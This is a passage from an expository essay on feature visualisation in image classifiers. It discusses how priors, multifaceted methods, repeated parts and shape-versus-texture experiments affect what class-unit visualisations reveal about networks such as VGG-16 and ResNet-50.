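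This is good evidence for part of step 1. A rule about neighbouring pixels is the same for bananas and grocery stores, so it can't supply the shape of a banana. If a search under this rule produces an image of a banana, the shape has to come from the network.

But the rule may also remove something else that the unit responds to. For example, a unit that is linear in the pixels, as before, could have weights w = u + n, where u is a smooth, recognisable pattern, n is a fine, unrecognisable one, and u · n = 0. With 2λ = 1, the class visualisation is u + n and scores ‖u‖² + ‖n‖². If ‖u‖ = 1 and ‖n‖ = 3, the score is 10 and n accounts for 9 of it, so it would be wrong to attribute the score to the recognisable pattern.

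A blur that removes n completely leaves u, which scores 1. Step 1 is now true, because the image contains only the recognisable pattern. But the unit still responds to n, which the image no longer shows. The prior has moved the problem from step 1 to step 2, the claim that the pattern represents what excites the unit in general.

### Random shifts, rotations and changes of scale

Another kind of prior changes the image at random before each step. In place of S_c(I), the search maximises the average

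E_τ[S_c(τ(I))]

over random transformations τ. The program doesn't compute this average. It draws a new transformation at each step, and over many steps the effects add up. Mahendran and Vedaldi use random shifts, known as jitter. *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. The information added is that a small movement doesn't change what an image shows. This is true of every class.

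For a linear unit, jitter only blurs the weights. The average of w · τ(I) over all shifts equals w̃ · I, where w̃ is the average of shifted copies of the weights. Fine waves in the weights cancel out in this average because the peaks of one copy fall on the troughs of another. But if a deep network responds to a shape in several positions, jitter preserves the shape and suppresses patterns that activate the unit only when exactly aligned with the pixel grid. For AlexNet's tree frog unit, Mahendran and Vedaldi found larger and crisper structures with jitter than without.

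They attribute this to the early layers, which sample the image at widely spaced positions. The gradient has the same spacing, and random shifts fill the gaps. *Feature Visualization* similarly traces part of the fine noise to pooling and to filters that move several pixels at a time, both of which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. On this account, some of the noise comes more from the network's layout than from what it learned about the class. The network still responds strongly to images containing the noise, and *Feature Visualization* links these patterns to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a network give a wrong answer.

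### Searching among waves instead of pixels

The Fourier method in *Feature Visualization* keeps the same objective but changes the numbers that the program adjusts:

I = F⁻¹(a ⊙ z)

The list z has one entry for each wave, a is a fixed list of scales, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and F⁻¹ adds the waves up into an image. The scales are larger for long waves, roughly as in photographs, where a wave's strength is inversely proportional to its frequency. A plain gradient step on z changes each wave of the image by a² times the gradient for that wave. A two-pixel wave has 16 times the frequency of a 32-pixel wave, so for the same gradient it grows 256 times more slowly. The method also accounts for correlations between colours, measured in the training photographs.

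The method leaves every image possible and doesn't change any image's score, so the peaks stay where they were. It changes the route the search takes, and so can change which peak the search approaches. The researchers who proposed it couldn't tell whether it only speeds up the ascent or also favours different peaks. They observed that the score keeps rising slowly for as long as the ascent continues, so in practice the image depends on the route.

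The linear case shows what this prior contributes. Let Σ be the covariance table of photographs, which records for each pair of pixel values how much they vary together. From a blank image, a gradient step on the pixels gives a multiple of w, the weights of the unit. If the scales match the statistics of photographs, a step on the waves gives a multiple of

Σw

Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one pixel value and the class score across photographs. Fine patterns that hardly occur in photographs are therefore faint in the image. In the example with u and n, suppose photographs vary by 10 along u but only by 0.1 along n. Then u changes their scores by about 10 and n by about 0.3, although n has the larger weights. Leaving out n is therefore an improvement for someone interested in photographs. Σw is also the direction of the peak of the tilted distribution that Zhou and colleagues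 use, if the natural images follow a bell-shaped distribution with covariance Σ.

The same calculation shows a drawback of using a prior. Suppose that a unit responds to one pixel and ignores a second, so w = (1, 0), and that both pixels have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Then Σw = (1, 0.8). The second pixel is bright in the image only because it is usually bright in photographs when the first one is. The more a prior fills in what normally occurs together, the harder it is to tell from the image what causes a high score and what only accompanies the cause. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a spectrum from unconstrained search to the choice of existing photographs, and warns of misleading correlations at the more constrained end.

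### Fixed wave strengths

Fel and colleagues found that the Fourier method's images from a transformer network contain far more fine detail than photographs do. They did not see this with older networks such as VGG. Their method, MACO, therefore fixes the strength of every wave and adjusts only its position, or phase:

I = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)), where r is the average of |F(x)| over ImageNet photographs x

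The search changes the phases φ and keeps the strengths r fixed. Fel and colleagues chose this division because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. The squared strengths of the waves add up to ‖I‖², apart from a constant factor, so all MACO images have the same norm. Erhan and colleagues fixed the norm in 2009, and MACO also fixes how much each wave contributes to it. The strengths come from photographs of all classes together, so they still can't supply the outline of a particular object.

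MACO also produces a transparency mask, which fades out regions where the gradient was small during the ascent. The mask helps a viewer concentrate on regions that matter to the score, but it doesn't identify which pattern within a region matters.

When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's parts on FlexiViT, the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7 and the images became steadily less plausible. They measured plausibility as the distance inside the network between the images and photographs of the class. The last column compares the images with photographs as a group. Lower values mean a closer match in both of the last two columns.

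| Images from FlexiViT | Class score | Distance to class photographs | Distance between groups (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 5.12 | 571.7 | 211.0 |
| without the mask | 5.05 | 617.9 | 208.1 |
| without the mask or crops | 8.18 | 680.1 | 299.2 |
| without the mask, crops or noise | 11.7 | 707.3 | 324.5 |
| Fourier method, complete | 3.22 | 673.3 | 259.0 |
| Fourier method without random changes | 12.4 | 735.9 | 312.5 |

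The crops and noise seem to improve plausibility more here than the fixed wave strengths do. When neither method uses random changes, MACO is only slightly better than the Fourier method on the first distance and slightly worse on the second. On both distances, the complete Fourier method beats MACO without crops and noise.

The paper acknowledges that an image may have to look unlike natural images to reveal a spurious feature, one that the network relies on although it isn't part of the class. Such an image would score worse on the paper's own measures.

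A regular grid concentrates its strength in a few waves, but no wave in a MACO image can be stronger than its average in photographs. If a unit had learned to respond to the block pattern of compressed image files, for example, MACO could show that pattern only faintly. A person who saw a natural-looking animal instead would have no reason to suspect that the unit responds to the block pattern.

### Images from a generator

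*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) uses a much stronger prior, a second network that has learned to generate images. The authors applied it to the output units of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and describe the results as highly interpretable. In the general form of this approach, a generator G turns a short list of numbers z into an image G(z). The program keeps the weights of both networks fixed and climbs the class score by changing z:

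z ← z + η J_G(z)ᵀ ∂S_c/∂I

where J_G(z) holds the derivative of each pixel value with respect to each entry of z. For a small step, the image changes by about η J_G J_Gᵀ ∂S_c/∂I. This has the same form as the step among waves, with J_G J_Gᵀ in place of Σ. If the gradient contains a change that the generator can't draw, that change has no effect.

Fel and colleagues reject generators for this reason, arguing that nobody can separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's. They left generators out of their comparison because the images would inevitably look realistic. The objection is strong, but it applies more to the details of an image than to its subject. A generator that receives no class label has no information about whether to draw a dumbbell or a dalmatian, so that choice comes from the class unit. But a generator that has only learned to draw dog faces with eyes will include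 eyes in a picture of a dalmatian even if the unit responds only to the spots.

A related approach uses a model of how likely each image is. It searches for the image with the highest value of

log p(I) + log P_c(I)

If the classifier's p(c | I) and the image prior p(I) are both correct, then by Bayes' rule log p(c | I) + log p(I) equals log p(I | c) plus a constant. Maximising this sum is then a search for the most likely image of class c, which is useful for generating pictures. But two classifiers with correct probabilities would lead to the same picture even if they computed those probabilities from different features, so the picture would not show which features a classifier used.

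### Images matched to photographs of the class

VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, uses 50 randomly chosen photographs of the class being visualised. It records the activations the photographs cause in several layers of the network, and the synthetic image has to reproduce the distribution of these activations.

Each filter gives one activation at every position. The program sorts the activations for each photograph and averages the sorted lists over the 50 photographs. It then gives the largest average value to the position where the synthetic image has its largest activation, the second largest to the second, and so on. These values are the targets t_i for the activations z_i, and the search reduces

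(1/n) Σ (z_i − t_i)²

Suppose a filter has the activations (5, 0, 2, 1) at four positions, and the sorted averages from the photographs are 0, 1, 3 and 4. The targets are then (4, 0, 3, 1), and the error is 0.5. The rule specifies how many strong and weak activations there should be but not where. If the photographs contain one dog each, an image covered with dog faces will have too many strong activations for face filters. Early layers mainly determine colours and textures, and later ones add shape.

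In its basic form for class units, VITAL's calculation uses neither the class score nor the weights w_c. The label only selects the photographs. If someone swapped the weights of the dumbbell and dalmatian units, VITAL would still produce a dumbbell for "dumbbell". A recognisable dumbbell is therefore not evidence of what the unit detects, because the method started from photographs of dumbbells. The image does indicate how much information about dumbbells reaches the class units, because it can only reproduce what the hidden layers' activations preserve.

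Görgün and colleagues see the photographs as a safeguard against repetition and artificial colours. They point out that maximising a unit rewards both, whereas matching discourages them unless they appear in real images. They also tested how much VITAL depends on its reference photographs, using ResNet50 and CLIP to classify the generated images.

| Reference photographs | Right class, ResNet50 | Right class, CLIP |
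|---|---|---|
| 5 from the training set | 99.5% | 57.6% |
| 50 from the training set | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| From the test set | 99.3% | 61.6% |
| With 5 from other classes added | 99.97% | 61.0% |
| With 10 from other classes added | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| With 20 from other classes added | 99.9% | 47.3% |

The method also worked with CIFAR-10, a different set of small photographs. The authors conclude that VITAL doesn't depend on the original training photographs and tolerates some contamination. Both conclusions seem right, but neither answers the charge of circularity, since the test photographs show the same class. The contamination experiment even supports the charge, because CLIP recognises a smaller share of the images as photographs of other classes are added to the reference set, although the class unit hasn't changed. When the authors chose reference photographs without regard to class,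 the images were no longer coherent.

Görgün and colleagues' better answer is a variant that does involve the class unit. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the class score and works backwards to assign each activation a share of it. The program multiplies the activations by these shares before matching them. For the class agaric, the resulting image shows mainly the mushroom's cap and its colouring. They describe a trade-off between images that people can interpret and images that are faithful to the network's reasoning. The variant's images are less complete, but they are more relevant to what a class unit detects.

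### Networks trained to resist small changes

All these priors act on the search. One can also change the network, so that plain gradient ascent needs much less help. Adversarial training does this by looking for the most harmful small change to each training photograph and adjusting the weights to classify the changed photograph correctly:

minimise, over the weights, the average of max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) error(I + δ, c)

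The limit ε sets how large the change δ may be. Fel and colleagues cite 2019 papers by Santurkar, Engstrom and their co-authors, among others, for the observation that robustly trained networks produce fewer of the fine patterns. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) reproduces class images from one such network, a ResNet. These images came from projected gradient ascent, which brings the image back within a fixed distance of its starting point after each step. It also helped a little that the search began from random images with the average colours and pixel correlations of training photographs instead of plain noise.

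A linear classifier shows why adversarial training makes a difference. Between classes a and b, a change of size ε can reduce the correct class's lead by up to ε‖w_a − w_b‖. If a faint texture distinguishes huskies from Eskimo dogs in every photograph, but a change smaller than ε can add or remove it, ordinary training still rewards the network for using that texture. Adversarial training makes the texture useless, so the network has to rely on larger differences, which people are also more likely to see.

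The robust network's husky unit was trained differently from an ordinary one and may ignore the very features the ordinary unit depends on, so its image can't be taken as a clearer picture of what the ordinary unit detects. The penalty on large gradients that Srinivas and Fleuret tested also changed the network, which made its synthetic images easier to classify.

A robust ResNet has the same kinds of filters, pooling and labels as an ordinary one. If plain ascent gives recognisable images on the robust network and noise on the ordinary one, the layout of the layers can't be the only cause of the noise. Much of the noise probably reflects patterns to which the ordinary network is sensitive. A prior that removes these patterns makes the image easier to read, but it also hides part of the unit's response.

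## One image for a class whose members differ

Step 2 of the inference assumes that the pattern in a class visualisation represents what excites the unit in general. But a class visualisation is a single image, and photographs in one ImageNet class can look very different from each other. Bell peppers are red, green or yellow, and the grocery store unit has to score high for both shopfronts and shelves of fruit.

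### How one peak hides another

Suppose a bell pepper unit responds to two colours. Divide an image into four patches and describe each by a number x, which is positive if the patch is redder than average and negative if it is greener. For each patch, one hidden unit computes max(x, 0) and another computes max(−x, 0). The class unit gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.9:

S(I) = Σ_i [max(x_i, 0) + 0.9 max(−x_i, 0)]

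With the penalty of the 2013 method and λ = 1/2, each patch has a peak at x = 1 and a slightly lower one at x = −0.9. The best image is therefore entirely red and scores 4. An entirely green image with every patch at x = −0.9 scores 3.24, or 81% as much, but a person who saw only the red image would have no reason to expect a green one to score so high.

Gradient ascent from noise may not find the red image. Each patch moves towards the colour it starts nearer to, so there are 16 possible results, 14 of which mix the colours. In a real network the patches aren't independent, but something similar seems to happen. *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) describes the 2013 method's images as composites of object parts in different styles.

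*XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) also gives more direct evidence of several peaks. It searches for images that excite units of CaffeNet and other networks by changing the inputs of an image generator at random and keeping the changes that raise the score, so it needs no gradients. Different random starts led to different images with scores usually within about 10% of each other. When Xiao and Kreiman blended the generator inputs of two such images, the halfway image typically excited CaffeNet's class units less than either original. The pepper example has the same dip. Halfway between all red and all green, every patch has x = 0.05 and the image scores only 0.2. A single curved ridge of high scores could also produce a dip, so the result doesn't prove that the peaks are separate.

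### Switching off part of the network

Wei and colleagues tried to draw the different styles one at a time. Normally the image determines which hidden units pass on the gradient, but they chose these units themselves during the ascent. In the pepper example, switching off the red units would leave only the green peak.

They first kept only a few of the 6 × 6 positions in the last convolutional layer active. The terrier class produced a dog's head at every position, whereas the monastery class produced domes at the top, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom. They then grouped photographs by their activations in the last hidden layer and kept only the units typical of one group active. The resulting images differed in scale, angle, colour and content. When they switched units off at random instead, the choice of units affected the style more than the starting image did.

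Wei and colleagues also explain why the final layer can easily accommodate several styles. The class score is linear in h(I), so if two photographs have the same top class, any weighted average of their activations has that top class too, even if no photograph produces that average. In the pepper example, a patch can't activate the red unit and the green unit at once, but both have positive weights.

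However, this method's images maximise the class unit's response in an altered network, and the evidence for them is visual. It doesn't show how strongly the unit in the original network responds to each style. The prior also compares small patches of the image with patches from photographs of the same class, so some of the colours come from those photographs.

### Ten starting images for each class

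Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call the different kinds of image that excite a unit its facets. They leave CaffeNet and the class score unchanged and vary only the image from which the ascent starts:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class.
2. Run each photograph through the network and record h(I), the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer.
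3. Reduce each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the lists vary most.
4. Place the photographs on a plane with t-SNE, a method that puts photographs with similar lists close together.
5. Divide them into ten clusters with k-means, which alternates between assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its points.
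6. In each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
7. Run gradient ascent on the class score from this blurred average, with the total variation and jitter described earlier.

In the pepper example, an average of red peppers would have a slightly positive x in each patch, so the ascent would make all four patches red.

For bell pepper, the method produced images of a single red pepper on a white background, several red ones together, yellow ones, and green ones on the plant or on a cutting board. The convertible images showed cars of different colours from the front or the rear. The fishing reel images showed reels against white, dark, blue or green backgrounds, reels next to fish on grass, and people fishing at sea. The grocery store images showed rows of produce in different colours, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park.

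CaffeNet ranked custard apple first for one of the grocery store images and fig first for another, with grocery store second both times. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs, some of which show rows of apples or artichokes under the label "grocery store". A row of fruit can raise the grocery store score but raise the fruit's score more, like the first pixel in the two-dog example. An ascent on the class score would not necessarily have made grocery store the top class without priors, though Nguyen and colleagues believe it surely would have. In the two-dog example, multiplying the dalmatian image (3, 1) by any positive number still leaves the rival class ahead.

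### Facets of the photographs or of the unit

One could object that these facets reflect the photographs as much as the unit. The researcher sets the number of clusters, so k-means will divide even a uniform class into ten. The clusters don't depend on the class unit's weights either, since all 1,000 class units share h(I). Each starting image also has the colours and layout of its cluster, so the ten images would differ before any ascent, whatever the unit detected.

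But the ascent does depend on the class unit, and Nguyen and colleagues found that it could move far from its starting image. In the same way as before, they clustered the 1,000 validation photographs with the highest ostrich scores, at most 50 of which belong to the ostrich class. One cluster consisted mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes, yet the ascent from its average produced ostriches. In another test, they started from blends of two different kinds of ostrich photograph. The ascent usually converged on one kind and changed the details, including the number of birds. For the fishing reel class, an ascent that started from a photograph of a fish added more fish instead of reels. The added fish weren't in the photograph, so they are better evidence about the unit than the original fish.

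Visualisations that started from images of stuffed or cut peppers ended up showing whole peppers. Nguyen and colleagues offer three explanations: the starting image may have guided the ascent too weakly, the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that the ascent reaches their peak even from distant starting points. Only the second would mean that the unit ignores stuffing, so a facet's absence from the visualisations is weak evidence that the unit ignores it.

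If the ascent stays with the kind of image it started from, the result is also ambiguous, because there may be a peak nearby or the ascent may not have travelled far. Comparing each facet's class score with those of its starting image and the other facets would help, but the paper doesn't report these scores. Xiao and Kreiman's searches are useful here because they began from random generator inputs rather than photographs of the class. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) likewise uses the randomness of the ascent to reveal different facets. The evidence that a class unit has several facets therefore doesn't come only from clusters of photographs, though the number of facets and how much each one matters are much less certain.

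Fel and colleagues apply a newer version of the idea to all 1,000 classes of a ResNet50. CRAFT splits the activations for photographs of a class into a few recurring patterns, and MACO then generates an image to match each pattern. These images are more specific than a single image for the whole class, but the patterns again come from photographs.

### Forcing the images to differ

*Feature Visualization* credits the method of starting images with only "limited success" and proposes to optimise several images together, with a reward for being different. For each image a, one first computes a table G_a from the activations in some layer:

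G_a[i, j] = Σ (activation of filter i) × (activation of filter j)

The sum covers all positions in the image. The table records which filters are active together but not where, so moving a texture to another place hardly changes it. The search then maximises

Σ_a S(I_a) − μ Σ_a Σ_(b≠a) cos(G_a, G_b)

where μ sets the weight of the diversity term. The cosine is 1 if two tables have the same proportions, and 0 if two images activate entirely different filters.

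The published examples are hidden units of GoogLeNet. For one unit, ordinary ascent produced what looked like the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes and downward curves. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur. The photographs that activated it broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to several kinds of ball.

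The formula allows the diversity term to add details that don't affect the unit's score. Suppose that adding a pattern d to an image leaves the score unchanged. Nothing in ordinary ascent favours adding d, but the diversity term favours adding it to one image and not another, because this makes the images less similar without lowering the score. A viewer might then count two facets that the unit doesn't distinguish. *Feature Visualization* reports that the diversity term can cause unrelated details, such as eyes, to appear. The absence of a detail from a high-scoring image is therefore more informative than its presence. A high-scoring image without eyes shows that the unit doesn't need them, but eyes in an image don't show that the unit responds to them, since the diversity term may have added them.

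The variety may also be unnatural. For the ball unit, one might want footballs in one image and tennis balls in another, but the diversity term doesn't separate them cleanly. Clusters of photographs separate them better, though they may be less useful for predicting how a network behaves on other data.

### Responses below the peak

Even a set of images showing different facets shows only what produces peaks in a unit's score, leaving the rest of its behaviour unknown. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) argues this for both synthetic images and top-scoring photographs. The ostrich unit also gave fairly high scores to leopards and lizards, but ascent towards an ostrich removes these animals from the picture, so the finished image doesn't reveal this response. The nine highest-scoring photographs, a common alternative, may also show only one of many facets, according to the survey *Understanding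 Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). However, one can also look at photographs with middling scores, while ascent always seeks the highest score.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much these weaker responses matter. They set each hidden channel of ResNet-50 (the outputs of one filter at all positions) to zero in turn and recorded how much the accuracy and the training error changed for each of the 50,000 validation photographs. They then ranked the photographs by how strongly each one activated the channel and added up the sizes of the changes.

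| Photographs with the highest activation | Share of the effect, all channels | Share of the effect, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

A photograph in the top 0.2% has nearly eight times the average effect, but there are only 100 such photographs, and together they account for 1.5% of the total effect. A channel's weaker responses can also be to a different subject. One channel in the last group of layers responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so a synthetic image that showed only skis would not reveal its response to the animals.

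Oikarinen and Weng tested hidden channels, not class units. A class unit's label gives it a single role, so its weaker responses may vary less. They still matter because the softmax uses all 1,000 scores for every photograph. Only one validation photograph in 1,000 shows a dalmatian. For the other 999, the dalmatian unit helps the network answer correctly by scoring lower than the right class, and a dalmatian visualisation can't show how the unit does this.

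### Evidence that lowers the score

The ascent tends to switch off hidden units with negative weights. Suppose a dalmatian unit computes

S = 3h₁ − 2h₂

where h₁ responds to black spots and h₂ to stripes. If spots can appear without activating h₂, the class visualisation contains spots and no stripes. It would look exactly the same if the weight of h₂ were zero. But a photograph with h₁ = h₂ = 1 scores 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. The viewer can't tell whether stripes count against a dalmatian or make no difference.

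Running the ascent in reverse gives an image with a very low score. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), a test of hidden units, participants saw images with very low activations next to images with very high ones. A few said the comparison was a crucial clue because it let them rule out the wrong answer. For a class unit, a low-scoring image could reveal a strong negative influence, but again it would show only one extreme, not everything that lowers the score. It would also miss features that count against a dalmatian only by raising another class's score.

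### Scores beyond those of photographs

The peak may also lie far above anything a photograph can reach. Xiao and Kreiman measured this for CaffeNet's goldfish unit.

| Image | Goldfish score |
|---|---|
| Best of 10,000 random ImageNet photographs | 30.67 |
| Best of all 1,431,167 photographs | 40.55 |
| Synthetic image | 72.42 |

The best photograph shows a goldfish, so the unit is clearly meant to detect goldfish. But the synthetic image scores almost 32 points more than any of the photographs, even though a generator kept it fairly natural. Across 100 CaffeNet class units, the synthetic images also scored significantly higher than the best photographs. A feature that raises the score from 40 to 72 may not be the one that separates a photograph scoring 30 from one scoring 10. Xiao and Kreiman caution that even a varied set of optimal images doesn't fully characterise a unit.

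The gap is wider for the hidden units in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Synthetic images made with the Fourier method activated these units about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs did. To remove the gap, the researchers tried stopping the ascent as soon as the activation matched that of photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features. For these units, recognisable patterns emerged only after the activation exceeded the range that photographs produce.

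## Textures and repeated parts in dalmatian and husky images

The 2013 dalmatian image shows black spots on pale patches, with hints of dogs' heads among them. The husky image shows grey and white fur, with eyes and muzzles in several places. Neither contains one complete dog with a clear outline. The other images that Simonyan and colleagues made are similar, and Nguyen and colleagues mention dog faces, fox ears and cup handles as recognisable features in them. These images alone may not be enough to conclude that a dog unit detects spots, fur and eyes and ignores the shape of the dog.

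Chollet (2016) reached a similar conclusion about VGG-16 in *How convolutional neural networks see the world*, a post on the blog of the neural network library Keras. He made images for the classes sea snake and magpie. VGG-16 gave the sea snake image a probability of 0.999, although it did not look like a sea snake. The magpie image resembled a magpie only in its local textures, such as feathers and "maybe a beak or two". Chollet warned against assuming that a network that classifies magpies accurately understands what they look like. In his view, it has learned a hierarchy of filters and a mapping from combinations of filters to labels. A note now calls the post "very outdated", but a more recent Keras code example, *Visualizing what convnets learn*, still links to it for interpretation and describes image classifiers as breaking their inputs down into texture filters.

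The warning is sensible, but the two images are weak evidence that VGG-16 ignores shape. Chollet maximised the class probability, and his published code for the gradient ascent uses no blur, random shifts or penalty. Without such a prior, searches usually produce unrecognisable images, regardless of how the network classifies photographs. Expecting a network that uses a magpie's shape to produce a picture of a magpie also applies a human standard to it.

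*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* reaches almost the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. Its images from four networks show red-and-black spots for the ladybird, orange-and-black wings for the monarch butterfly, and yellow-green clusters for the pineapple. The paper infers that the class units capture "global structures" and not just local textures, but spots and clusters are textures too. One of the networks, MobileNet, produced several ladybirds or butterflies in one image, which the paper attributes to the network relying strongly on local features. One needs to know why the optimisation would repeat a part before drawing either conclusion.

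### Why parts repeat

In ResNet50 and many other networks, the last convolutional layer gives a list of activations h_p for each of 7 × 7 positions p. The network averages these lists before it computes the class scores:

S_c(I) = (1/49) Σ_p w_c · h_p(I) + b_c

Suppose a husky's face at one position gives w_c · h_p = 40. One face then adds 40/49, or about 0.8, to the husky score, and copies of the face at 25 positions add about 20.4. No term in the formula raises the score for having only one head, or for having the head at one end of a body.

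*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) uses a bicycle as an example. If a network only adds up the evidence from separate patches, an image of five loose wheels gives it more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real one does.

A limit on the norm of the image does not prevent repetition. Suppose the response to a patch rises in proportion to its contrast, and one copy with the full permitted norm ρ scores gρ. To fit n copies into the same norm, each has to be fainter, with a norm of ρ/√n. Together they score

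n × gρ/√n = √n gρ

Twenty-five faint faces score five times as much as one strong face. This may partly explain why class visualisations spread an object's parts over the whole image.

In AlexNet, VGG-16 and the 2013 network, the convolutional layers are followed by fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for each filter at each position instead of averaging over positions. Each of the 4,096 units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer has 7 × 7 × 512, or 25,088, weights. As Chollet explains, this is why these layers restrict the network to images of 224 × 224 pixels. A muzzle activates much the same filters wherever it appears, but the later weights could increase the husky score for a muzzle in the middle and reduce it for one in a corner.

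Repetition in these networks must therefore come from what they have learned. Dogs' heads appear in many positions in photographs, so training favours weights that tolerate these shifts. If a muzzle raises the husky score at every position, even by different amounts, the ascent can increase the score by putting one at each. This would explain why, in the earlier experiments by Wei and colleagues, terrier heads appeared at every position but monastery doors, which photographs almost never show above the domes, appeared only at the bottom.

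Repetition is thus more informative in VGG-16, where it suggests that the class unit has learned to accept a part in many positions, than in ResNet50, where the averaging already makes this likely. Pooling can't be the only cause, because Görgün and colleagues found highly repetitive patterns in Fourier and MACO images from both ResNet50 and ViT-L-32, a transformer that doesn't average filter activations this way. The random crops used during the ascent may add to the repetition, because every crop has to score highly on its own.

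### Deleting the copies

Many of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved on AlexNet repeat one element, such as the buttons of a remote control. The copies might have appeared only because the indirect encoding makes repetition easy. To test whether the extra copies affected the class probability, the team removed some of them by hand and ran the images through AlexNet again. The probability fell in many of the images, though only slightly.

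The extra copies therefore did help in this network, which has fully connected layers. Nguyen and colleagues infer that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the global structure of objects. They argue that a network that had learned the structure of a fox should be less confident about an image with many pairs of fox ears.

The small fall in probability is hard to interpret, because a probability close to 1 barely changes with the class score. A probability of 0.9999 corresponds, as before, to a lead of 9.2 over the other classes combined. If deleting copies halves this lead to 4.6, the probability only falls to 0.99. The class scores would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't report them.

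The experiment doesn't fully support the inference about global structure. Deleting an ear shows only whether that ear contributed to the score, and a unit's score can increase with each ear and also increase for a whole fox. Testing whether the fox's outline contributes would require arranging the same ears into a complete fox and comparing the scores.

### When shape and texture disagree

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared shape and texture as cues in images that look far more like photographs. They took 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 everyday categories such as cat, dog, elephant and bottle. All four networks tested had classified every picture correctly. A style-transfer program then made 1,280 images by combining the shape from one picture with the texture from another,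 for example a cat's shape with an elephant's skin.

Ten people and the four networks assigned each image to a category. The standard measure, set out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and N_texture the number that match the texture.

| | Answers that match the shape | Answers that match the texture |
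|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

ResNet-50 gave an image of a cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant. No cat class was among its top three predictions, although people still called the image a cat.

The percentages leave out answers that match neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial share of the images were hard for both people and networks. If a network gave 80 shape answers, 320 texture answers and 880 wrong ones, its shape bias would be 20%, although most of its answers matched neither cue.

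Geirhos and colleagues also replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting and trained a ResNet-50 on the results. Its share of shape answers was 81%, up from 22% when trained on ordinary photographs. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely on either shape or texture, and training on ordinary ImageNet photographs favours texture.

This is strong evidence that VGG-16 often classifies by texture when texture and shape conflict. It is consistent with the spots and fur in the class visualisations, but the experiment doesn't test the dalmatian or husky unit. "Dog" is one of the 16 categories, so a husky shape labelled "Eskimo dog" counts as a correct shape answer, and the experiment can't show which cue separates one breed from another.

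### Classification from small patches

Brendel and Bethge asked how much a network can achieve without any knowledge of an object's overall shape. They altered ResNet-50 so that each activation in its last convolutional layer depends on only a small square of the image. The new network, called BagNet, works as follows:

1. Take a square patch of 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side.
2. Compute a list of 2,048 activations from that patch alone.
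3. Use a linear classifier to turn the list into a score for each of the 1,000 classes.
4. Repeat this for patches all over the image, and average the scores.

BagNet averages the scores of an image's patches, ignoring where the patches are. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, the right class was among its five highest scores for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about as often as for AlexNet. With 33 × 33 pixels, this rose to 87.6%. The patches with the strongest evidence for animals often contained eyes or legs. Flamingos scored highly because of their beaks, which also led to confusion with storks and other birds.

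A network can therefore do well on ImageNet's husky images by recognising the parts of a husky, without using how they are arranged. But BagNet's success doesn't show that VGG-16 works this way, since an ordinary network can also use the arrangement.

Brendel and Bethge therefore tested VGG-16 itself. They rebuilt photographs as textures, preserving which filters are active together but scrambling where they are active. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.1% on the original photographs to 79.4% on the scrambled ones, which people found much harder to recognise. In another test, they covered several parts of a photograph. When the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart, covering them together changed a VGG-16 class score by close to the sum of the changes from covering each part alone. Deeper networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts.

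VGG-16 thus seems to depend mainly on collections of local features, as the husky image suggests. Their arrangement also has some effect, since scrambling the images lowered the network's accuracy by almost 11 percentage points. Part of this loss may come from damage to the local features, which the synthetic textures don't reproduce perfectly.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion of Geirhos and colleagues and raise three objections to the method:

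- The texture in a combined image carries colours and pieces of shape along with it. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also prints examples in which contours have leaked into the texture.
- The texture fills the background as well as the object, so it occupies more of the image than the shape does.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

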